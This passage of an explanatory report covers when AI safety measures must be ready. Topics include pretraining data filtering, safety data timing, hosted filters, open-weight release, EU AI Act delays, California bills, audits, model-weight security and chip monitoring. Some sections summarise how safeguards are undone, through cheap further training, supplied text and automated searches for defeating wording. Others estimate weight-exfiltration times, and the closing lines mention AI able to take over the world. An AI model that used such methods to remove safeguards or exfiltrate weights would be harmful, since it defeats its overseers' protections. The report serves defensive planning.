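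That tool also makes the last stage more urgent. Open-source maintainers often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this delay the patch gap. In their experiments, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. People who find a flaw customarily wait around 45 days after a fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. That wait protects users less if an attacker can work out the details from the fix. Maintainers can shorten the patch gap, and users can turn on automatic updates.

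It is harder to tell how much damage the head start prevented. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. Later that month, there was a wave of critical flaws that people in the industry called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept his view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" undersold the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

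A wave of newly published flaws means more work for everyone who has to install the fixes, but it is weak evidence of harm, because defenders who find more flaws also publish more. A quiet September is weak evidence that the head start was unnecessary, since partners had spent almost five months repairing some of the most widely used software. A better test would compare attacks on programs that Glasswing partners had scanned with attacks on similar programs that nobody had scanned.

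### Whether late fixes cost more

Programmers have long believed that a flaw becomes far more expensive to fix the later it is found. The standard version of this claim comes from the engineer Barry Boehm, who used data from large 1970s projects at companies such as IBM and TRW. Correcting a mistake in the requirements, the description of what a program must do, could cost about 100 times as much after delivery as at the start. In small projects the ratio was closer to 5.

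*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested whether problems take more work to fix the longer they stay in a program. It used data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had recorded how long they spent on each problem. Longer delays did not generally mean more work, and the paper found nothing like a hundredfold increase.

The teams all used a strict method with careful planning and early reviews, which may have stopped mistakes from spreading. Boehm's highest ratios came from requirements mistakes in large systems, where years of other work may depend on the mistake. Both results can therefore be right. A slip in one line of code is often as easy to correct after ten years as after one, but a design flaw like WEP's becomes harder to correct over time. The same is true, on a larger scale, of replacing the internet's encryption.

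Menzies and colleagues also counted only the developers' time, but a fix made after release takes users' time too. Suppose a fix takes a developer 10 hours whether it is written before or after release. If 5,000 organisations then spend 2 hours each testing and installing it, the total rises from 10 hours to 10,010. If the update installs itself and takes each organisation one minute of attention, the total is about 93 hours. A company that expects to fix its product late can save its customers a great deal of work by building in reliable automatic updates from the start.

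Log4j, a small open-source component inside many other programs, comes close to this example. Its volunteer maintainers released a fix for a serious flaw in December 2021, a little over two weeks after they learnt of it. Users then had to find out which of their programs contained Log4j, and often had to wait for the makers of those programs to issue updates. One American federal department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. A government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

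## Safeguards added at different stages of an AI model's life

An AI model's knowledge and behaviour depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little during training. A programmer can usually fix a mistake in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty line, but nobody knows how to find the parameters that hold a dangerous piece of knowledge and delete them cleanly. The developer therefore has to train the model further, put filters around it or start again.

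Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers count this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model is released when customers can use it or anyone can download it. After that, a developer that hosts the model on its own machines can still filter requests and answers, restrict access or withdraw the model. The times in the table are approximate, and larger models take longer to train.

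| Stage | Time for a change | Cost of repeating it | How easily someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the pretraining data | Days or weeks, but it takes effect only through a new pretraining run | Low for the filter, very high for the run | Cheaply, with the parameters, the missing data and some skill |
| Pretraining | Weeks or months | Very high | Cheaply, with the parameters, suitable data and some skill |
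| Post-training | Days or weeks | Usually much lower than for pretraining | Very cheaply, with the parameters |
| Filters and access limits | Hours or days | Low | Users sometimes get round them, and anyone with the parameters can leave them out |
| Withdrawal | Days | Customers lose the service | Only the developer can restore a hosted model, but downloaded copies keep working |

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip, which is more than ten days on 80 chips and costs about $80,000 at $4 an hour per chip. Training a model at the threshold in California's vetoed bill, 10²⁶ operations, takes more than 4,000 times as much computation. A developer who finds a gap in the data filter after such a run is unlikely to start again.

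*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes changes to pretraining data as powerful, but warns that experiments with them can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Developers can't tell whether a data filter worked until they have trained a model on the filtered text, so most of the evidence comes from small models.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

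In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents about a dangerous subject from the training data keeps a model from learning it. They used harmless stand-in questions to measure the models' knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list, about 8 per cent of the total. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests, but did no better than chance on the stand-in questions when they could not compare the possible answers.

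Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further on the missing subject. Previous safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, while the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Even training on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly eroded the post-training safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, but the filtered models still lacked the filtered knowledge. Post-training tends to suppress knowledge that remains in the parameters, whereas a filtered model has little of that knowledge to recover.

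This filter provides modest protection in financial terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to undo it costs less than $100. They also filtered the data for a family of specialised biological models, then restored almost all of the lost performance for under $80 per model. Both estimates exclude the cost of finding suitable data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the bigger obstacle because the stand-in data and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. For the biological models, however, most of the relevant data is already public. A filter is therefore most effective against people who lack the data or the skill to use it.

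Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of the dangerous subject helped against this, so the two safeguards work better together. But no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

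Data filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation, and the effect grew with each increase in model size. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

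A filter can remove too much as well as too little. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same methods can suppress any information someone considers unwanted. Removing too much is the easier mistake for a developer to correct. Rathi and Radford found that filtering achieves most of its effect early in training, so a developer could later train the missing material back in with reasonable effort. Attackers can also undo a filter easily, because knowledge is much easier to add late than to remove late.

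### Why a model may need harmful examples

Filtering training data is better at keeping facts out of a model than at changing its behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. A model can't describe an unusual laboratory method it has never read about, but it may still agree to help a burglar even if its training data never mentioned burglary.

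Removing every bad example from pretraining data can make later safety training harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on varying amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic text at first, but they were better at recognising toxicity, and post-training reduced their toxic output more easily. However, too much toxic text could make the models harder to steer.

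In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) sought a middle way between removing harmful text and leaving it unchanged. They rated web pages for harm and had an AI model rewrite harmful ones to explain the danger. They turned the worst pages into moral lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages so that the model being trained would learn to predict the tag wherever text became dangerous. Together, these steps cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent.

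### When to introduce safety data

Maini and colleagues used their safety data from the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether starting later works better. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, after 60 per cent, or never. Before the safety data was introduced, models were trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe, so the models that never got the safety data show the effect of filtering alone.

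Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after ordinary post-training, and after further training on mathematics problems. Training on material unrelated to safety, such as mathematics, often weakens safe behaviour, and businesses do similar training when they adapt a model to their own work.

The study also compared two ways of producing text. In ordinary decoding, the model picks each token at random from the ten to which it assigns the highest probability. SafeBeam steers the model while it runs by keeping ten possible continuations at a time and discarding the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to a warning tag.

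| Test | Way of producing text | Safest time to introduce the safety data |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | Ordinary | 20% or 60% |
| After post-training | Ordinary | 20% or 60% |
| After extra mathematics training | Ordinary | About 20%, with 0% close behind |
| All three of these | SafeBeam | 0% |
| Automated search for wording that defeats the safeguards | Ordinary | No clear difference |
| Automated search for wording that defeats the safeguards | SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |

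Under ordinary decoding, models that started training on safety data after 20 to 60 per cent were often the most robust. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language well before it is trained on safety data, and that it may learn only shallow rules if the data comes earlier. They did not test this explanation. After the mathematics training, a start at 60 per cent was no longer among the best, which suggests that safety data can be introduced too late.

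SafeBeam worked best when the warning tags were present from the start of training, because the method depends on how well the model predicts them. A model trained with the tags from the start can learn from all 600 billion tokens, while one that first gets them 60 per cent of the way through has only 240 billion left. Consistent with this explanation, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the tags had been there from the start.

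The models trained only on safe text throughout pretraining were the least safe immediately afterwards, under ordinary decoding. Their training data contained neither harmful requests nor refusals, so they had little basis for recognising requests they should refuse. This agrees with Li and colleagues' findings on toxic text. It is also consistent with the results on dangerous knowledge, because Sam and colleagues measured whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether they had enough knowledge to help with them.

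Adding safeguards early did not visibly reduce the model's ability. Average scores on general tests were 37.2 per cent when the safeguards started at the beginning of training, 36.7 per cent when they started 20 per cent of the way through, 35.6 per cent when they started 60 per cent of the way through, and 36.1 per cent when they were never added.

The experiment's models are tiny by current standards, and starting a fifth of the way through a much longer training run may not have the same effect as starting a fifth of the way through 600 billion tokens. Starting earlier also meant using more safety data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, since starting at 20 per cent sometimes worked better than starting at 0 per cent, despite using less data. Even if starting at 20 per cent is best, developers would gain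 only 20 more days to finish the safety data in a 100-day pretraining run.

### Newer tests of timing

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) avoided part of the second weakness. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, at regular intervals, trained the model to do worse on some of the removed text. They used the same number of these suppression steps for every starting time. The table shows how much further medical training each model needed to match an unfiltered one, as a multiple of the amount needed after filtering alone.

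| Size of model | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million parameters | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million parameters | 13.5 | Not tested | 16.0 |

Suppression was hardest to undo at every model size when it started 60 per cent of the way through pretraining. In the largest of these models, however, starting at the beginning gave about 85 per cent as much resistance and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. The best starting time may therefore move earlier as models grow, but three small sizes are too few to settle this. In a model with a billion parameters, suppression from the beginning took 20 times as much further training to undo as filtering alone, but that was only 2.1 million tokens, or 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

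Behaviour is easier to change late. Tice and colleagues supplemented training text with AI-written documents in which AI systems face a tempting bad option and choose a good one. They then tested their models on thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. Straight after pretraining, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31 per cent, and adding the good examples lowered it to 9 per cent.

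After post-training, it made little difference when the models had read these examples. Models that read them throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for models that read them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Repeating that last step takes less than 0.2 per cent of the tokens in a full run, so a developer could try many versions. However, the models only chose between two written options, which is a weak test of how they behave in long, real tasks.

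A developer may also be able to use another model to make its own safer. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary model wrote answers while the small model from Maini and colleagues' project corrected its choice of each token. After extra mathematics training, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 5 percentage points with this method, compared with 11.6 with ordinary safety post-training. The method also worked on larger models from another family. If it works at the scale of commercial models, one team could do the expensive pretraining once and others could use the resulting model late in development.

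### Filters and access limits in service

When a company hosts a model, every customer uses the same copy. The company can put a classifier on the requests and answers, and replace it without retraining the model. When the company blocks a new way around its safeguards, the fix protects everyone immediately because customers don't have to install anything. Installation was the slowest stage for the security fixes in the previous section.

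Developers can repair these filters quickly, and they need to, because people keep finding low-effort ways around them, as Rathi and Radford note. A filter also catches only the misuse its developers anticipated, so a new kind can continue until someone notices it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend data filtering for hosted models too, as a second layer of protection against requests that get through.

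Access limits let a company offer dangerous abilities to a few vetted users, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Some versions need preparation before pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines risky knowledge to a small part of the parameters, which the developer can then remove from the public version and keep for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement that can come later, in which trusted users of a filtered model get access to a database of the missing material. This works because a filtered model can still use text it is given.

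### Release as the point of no return

A company can withdraw a hosted model within days. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order was easy to reverse, so a mistaken withdrawal would have interrupted service for less than three weeks.

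Withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm that users have already caused, and it cuts off harmless users along with dangerous ones. It also gets harder as users come to depend on the model. For example, a hospital that has built its appointment system on one model can't quickly switch to another. Companies can reduce this problem by keeping an older, safer model ready as a replacement.

No developer can recall an open-weight model, even if nearly every user cooperates. Suppose 10,000 people download a model before its developer discovers a serious danger, and 99 per cent of them agree to delete it. A hundred copies remain, and any one of their owners can put the model back online.

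After an open-weight release, the only safeguards left are those in the model's parameters, which users can change. Refusals learned in post-training are the weakest, since even harmless further training can erode them. The effects of safety data used in pretraining hold up better when a business adapts the model for ordinary work. Of the three, data filtering best resists someone seeking dangerous knowledge, but people with suitable data can still undo it cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not enough and that developers may also have to control access to the model or to the data that would restore its abilities.

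For a model whose misuse could be catastrophic, the decision to publish the parameters matters more than any safeguard built into the model. A developer that intends to publish them can host the model first and watch how people misuse it while it can still withdraw the model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for only two weeks, which is little time to find a fault, retrain the model and test it again.

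### What has to be ready before training starts

Before pretraining starts, the developer needs filters for dangerous knowledge, any plan to confine that knowledge to a removable part of the model, and any warning tags it wants to use for steering. Rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals can probably wait until about a fifth of the way through pretraining. Examples of good behaviour can be added at the end of pretraining, and refusal training comes afterwards. A company hosting a model can change the filters on requests and answers at any time, but it needs working filters and a way to withdraw the model by the day customers get access.

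A data filter must be ready by the start of pretraining, which may be months before release. Suppose a company pretrains a model from March to May, post-trains it in June and releases it on 1 July. Its engineers need two months to build a data filter and test it on small models. If they start on 1 February, they have five months until release, but the filter is ready a month after pretraining has begun. The company must then delay pretraining or save the filter for its next model. If that model begins pretraining in September, starting the filter a month late has delayed its use by six months.

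A set of examples of good behaviour that is ready on 1 April loses little of its value, because the company can still add it at the end of May. If the examples are not ready until August, a company that hosts its model can use them in an update, but one that published the parameters on 1 July can only offer a new version and hope that people switch to it.

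## Laws, standards and security measures for AI companies

A company can decide on its own to filter its training data, but a law needs a majority in a legislature and often cannot work until other bodies have written the technical details and appointed inspectors. A delay in any of these steps can delay the rest.

### How the EU AI Act fell behind

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. Its largest part covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. The makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and test accuracy. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

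The Act describes the duties in general terms, and technical standards were to spell out what a company must measure and record. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, which the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, counts as meeting the matching duty. Without such a standard, the company must work out for itself what the law requires, and a regulator may later disagree.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By late October 2026 only one standard was ready, on how a company should manage quality. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, 41 months after the request.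 After a standard is adopted, the Commission must still check that it matches the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

The first deadline was probably never realistic. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and allowed 23 months, but European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At that pace, they would be ready in May 2029. Smith, in *What happened*, attributes the delay to complex subject matter, an unusually large and varied committee, and legal requirements that no existing international work covered.

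In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) took emergency measures to finish their AI standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts. If a public consultation went well, the standards bodies could skip the final vote and leave any comments from the consultation for the next version. This saves months but weakens the outside review that might catch mistakes. The committee that designed WEP, the first Wi-Fi encryption, had too little outside review.

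### The postponement

Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission therefore proposed on 19 November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, in its digital omnibus package. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The table shows the dates that now apply.

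| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
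| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay did not affect the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The rules require developers to deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing them in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

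Businesses had asked for more time. Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* reports that in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE warned in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) of a "compliance cliff" if the duties started before the standards existed. A company that guessed what the standards would require might have to pay for the same work twice.

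Opponents replied that people would go without protection in the meantime. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from digital-rights campaigners, argued that reopening the law would itself create legal uncertainty. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection bodies, asked legislators to keep the original date for at least some duties, such as transparency. According to ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority, the two bodies accepted that some of the reasons for delay were at least partly objective.

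Postponing the high-risk rules also exempts more systems, because the rules apply to a system already on the market only if its maker significantly changes its design after they take effect. If one copy is sold before that date, every later copy of the same model is exempt too. If companies launch 50 high-risk systems a month, a 16-month postponement exempts another 800, possibly for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption also gives makers a reason not to improve old designs. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that the data protection bodies had objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021.

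The postponement seems reasonable for duties that companies cannot sensibly meet without a standard. It is harder to defend for duties that need little technical guidance, such as entering a system in a public database. Legislators also cut back that duty. AlgorithmWatch complains in *The AI Omnibus* that companies will have to disclose less in the database, so outsiders will find it harder to check whether they classify their systems correctly. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the rules for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the postponement only gives the EU more time.

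The same problem could return in 2027. The Commission first proposed tying the start date to the standards being ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. If CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard in June 2027 and the Commission again takes three months to list it, companies will have less than three months to apply it.

### A threshold that falling costs would have undermined

A rule can also take effect on time but later stop covering what it was meant to cover. This would have happened to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the cost threshold would have moved only with inflation. Supporters included the cost threshold partly to reassure universities and small companies, which could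 not spend that much.

The table follows a dangerous model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and $500 million to train in the first year. Each year, better methods halve the operations needed to train a model of the same ability, and the price of an operation falls by 30 per cent. Both rates are made up.

| Year | Operations | Cost | Would SB 1047 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | Yes |
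| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | $175 million | Yes |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | $61 million | No, because of the cost |
| 4 | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | $21 million | No, on both counts |

Dropping the cost test would have kept this model in scope for only one more year. A threshold based on operations alone still becomes outdated, because it measures the computation that goes into a model rather than what the model can do.

The EU made its threshold easier to change. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change that number itself, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. By comparison, the omnibus, which needed a full vote, took about eight months.

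California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It dropped the cost test and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A large company therefore stays covered when training gets cheaper, but a small company with an equally dangerous model is exempt from those duties. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

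Tests of what a model can do should stay useful longest, but they cost more than counting operations, and a developer may manipulate them. A law could use a low threshold for operations to select which models need testing, then use the test results to determine which duties apply. If the threshold became slightly outdated, the main drawback would be some unnecessary tests.

### Did early rules aim at the wrong targets?

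Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that nobody yet knows enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively, which is a deeper problem than badly chosen numerical limits. EU legislators first wrote rules for finished AI products and added general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after these had become important. Developers then began to improve models by letting them compute for longer when answering, which a limit on training computation does not cover.

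He is interested in two alternatives, but neither satisfies him. The first is rules that work however developers build AI, such as whistleblower protection, reporting duties and outside testing. He supports these but considers them too small for the problem. The second is rules that could take effect only once AI reaches a stated ability. He fears that a vague condition would leave companies unsure when the rules apply, while a precise one would tempt developers to make a model do badly on the test. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that has no effect for years.

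His criticism is strongest against compute thresholds and weaker against rules about how people use AI. If recruitment software unfairly rejects an applicant, the harm is the same whether its developer used more computation for training or for generating answers. The EU's high-risk rules are late, but most of what they regulate has not changed.

Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that a law against future dangers imposes costs before it brings benefits, so its opponents unite before it has helped anyone. He adds that officials become less willing to believe new warnings when earlier ones do not come true quickly. He thinks advocates should have put more of their effort after 2022 into building expert government bodies such as the AI safety institutes.

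Later events support him on institutions. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the American safety institute survived, renamed CAISI, and was still testing models in 2026. The evidence on early laws is more mixed. The governor who vetoed SB 1047 also commissioned a report on what to do instead, and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The failed bill may have sped up its successor, despite the opposition it created.

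Leicht grants that his case for waiting is weaker if dangerous abilities appear suddenly, without smaller accidents to warn people first. Waiting would also have left less time for any measure that takes years to build.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

In *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months, a period that ended on 30 April 2026. It asked for narrow rules that would make companies publish their safety policies and give them reasons to improve those policies. It also warned that governments that waited too long might regulate badly in a hurry.

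The table shows how long several measures took, or will take if they keep to their current dates.

| Measure | Start | Effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Drafting, September 2024 | Publication, July 2025 | 9 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 |
| EU ban on AI-made sexual images | Omnibus proposal, November 2025 | In force, December 2026 | 12 |
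| First EU standard for high-risk AI | Request, May 2023 | In use, October 2026 | 41 |
| First eight EU bans | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, February 2025 | 45 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, December 2027 | 79 |

Eighteen months was enough for a narrow law or a voluntary code, but not for a broad law that needed new standards and authorities, unless legislators had already started.

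When the time ran out, California required developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and could fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York had passed a similar law that was not yet in force. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Congress had passed no law on the safety of these models. Governments had done part of what Anthropic asked for, mostly on transparency.

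Anthropic's timing was good, whatever commercial interest it had in the rules. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 23 days before its deadline, and withheld it from general release because of the model's hacking ability. A government that has not prepared a suitable power can still act quickly, but only with the powers it already has. For example, in June the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

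### What the White House accord can deliver in three months

AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The first deadline is 93 days after the signing, but the White House announced the dates only on 3 December, which left 28 days.

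That is enough time to appoint people, sign contracts and agree on what the auditors may see. Companies that already have safety teams may have little left to do. But that time is too short for auditors to find out whether the controls work, because they first need to learn a company's systems, test them, and retest them after repairs.

For comparison, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. The Act required auditors to check companies' internal financial controls. Although auditing was already an established profession with trained staff, regulators did not approve the auditing standard until June 2004, and the first of these audits of large companies covered financial years that ended from mid-November 2004, more than two years after the Act. Small companies got several postponements, and in 2010 Congress permanently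 exempted the smallest from the outside audit.

Another risk is that audit contracts may not match the accord's minimum standards, because companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The steamboat law of 1838 similarly sent out inspectors, paid by the boat owners, without telling them what to look for. But auditors who start in December can at least find obvious gaps, and their early findings could improve the standards. Contracts that let auditors adopt new standards as they appear would avoid most of the problem.

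Four months is very little time to write standards, compared with 41 months for the EU's first. The quickest way to meet the January date is to write down what the companies already do. This would help if some of the six are well behind the others, but it would do little about weaknesses they all share. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a date risks mainly its reputation.

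### Protecting a model's weights

A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without its filters. The developer cannot get the copy back, so improving security after the theft protects only later models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the strongest attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
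|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Days of work and $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker | Weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, months and $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state | 100 experts, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years and $1 billion |

Some protections, such as limits on outgoing network traffic, are quick to add. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the machines holding it can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 200 days, and the limit still allows five million 2,000-byte answers a day. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of a package that did not aim to stop the most capable states. A limit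 on network traffic also does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

RAND judged that no company could reach security level 5 in 2024, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. It would take years mainly because some steps depend on others. As an illustration, suppose a developer needs 30 months to get chips that keep the model weights encrypted outside the processor, 24 months to build a secure site and 12 months to vet staff. If it does all three at once, testing can start after 30 months, when the chips are ready. Two six-month rounds of simulated attacks and repairs bring the total to 42 months, so a project that starts in December 2026 would end in June 2030.

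More money could pay for a second building crew or a second team of attackers, but in this example it would help only if it made the chips arrive sooner, and chip factories need months to make each batch whatever the customer pays. Money also cannot speed up a government's background checks very much, or reveal in a week what a patient attacker would do over a year.

Stealing a model benefits the thief less as similar models become freely available. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by roughly four to seven months, so strong protection for a given model may matter most in its first half-year. The protection has to be ready when a model valuable enough to justify a billion-dollar theft operation appears, and a developer that starts building it only then will be years late. Until the protection is finished, the developer can reduce the danger by keeping fewer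 copies, giving fewer employees access or postponing the training of such a model.

### Monitoring features in chips

Governments could also use chips to check whether AI developers keep to an agreement. The simplest feature shows roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond proves the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

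The Chip Security Act, a bill that American senators introduced in May 2025, would give exporters 180 days to add location checks to advanced chips. That deadline is plausible for chips that already contain a protected key, because they need only new software, and Nvidia had built an optional version of that software by December 2025. The deadline is far too short if the checks require new hardware.

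Proving what a chip has computed is much harder. For example, a government might want to know, without seeing a company's code, whether thousands of chips worked together on one large training run. Proving this would probably require new circuits and a casing that reveals tampering. Designing an advanced chip usually takes two to three years, and a serious mistake can add many months because the factory has to make the chip again. Outsiders also need time to look for flaws by attacking the design before the chips are sold, since a hardware flaw may be impossible to repair afterward.

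New chips would spread faster than safety features did in cars, because the stock of chips is growing quickly. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the feature from January 2029, half of all computing power will have it by January 2030 and seven-eighths by January 2032, even if nobody scraps an old chip.

The older chips still work, however, and their owners could use them for a secret project. Under the same assumption, starting in January 2030 instead would leave twice as much computing power without the feature. Each further year of delay would double that amount again, until the old chips wear out or cost too much to run. Better training methods make the problem worse, because they let the owner of a fixed number of old chips train a more capable model every year.

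## Choosing what to start when the deadline is unknown

A timetable for secure buildings or new chips shows when they will be ready, but not whether that is soon enough. Planners can use Mosca's inequality to check this only if they know how much time is left. Serious forecasts for AI run from about a year to many decades, so planners have to consider many possible dates.

### A wide range of dates

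Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), argues that planners should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates, because experts disagree and most are unsure of their own estimates. He forecasts when AI will have doubled the pace of scientific progress and be able to take over the world if its goals conflict with people's. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years.

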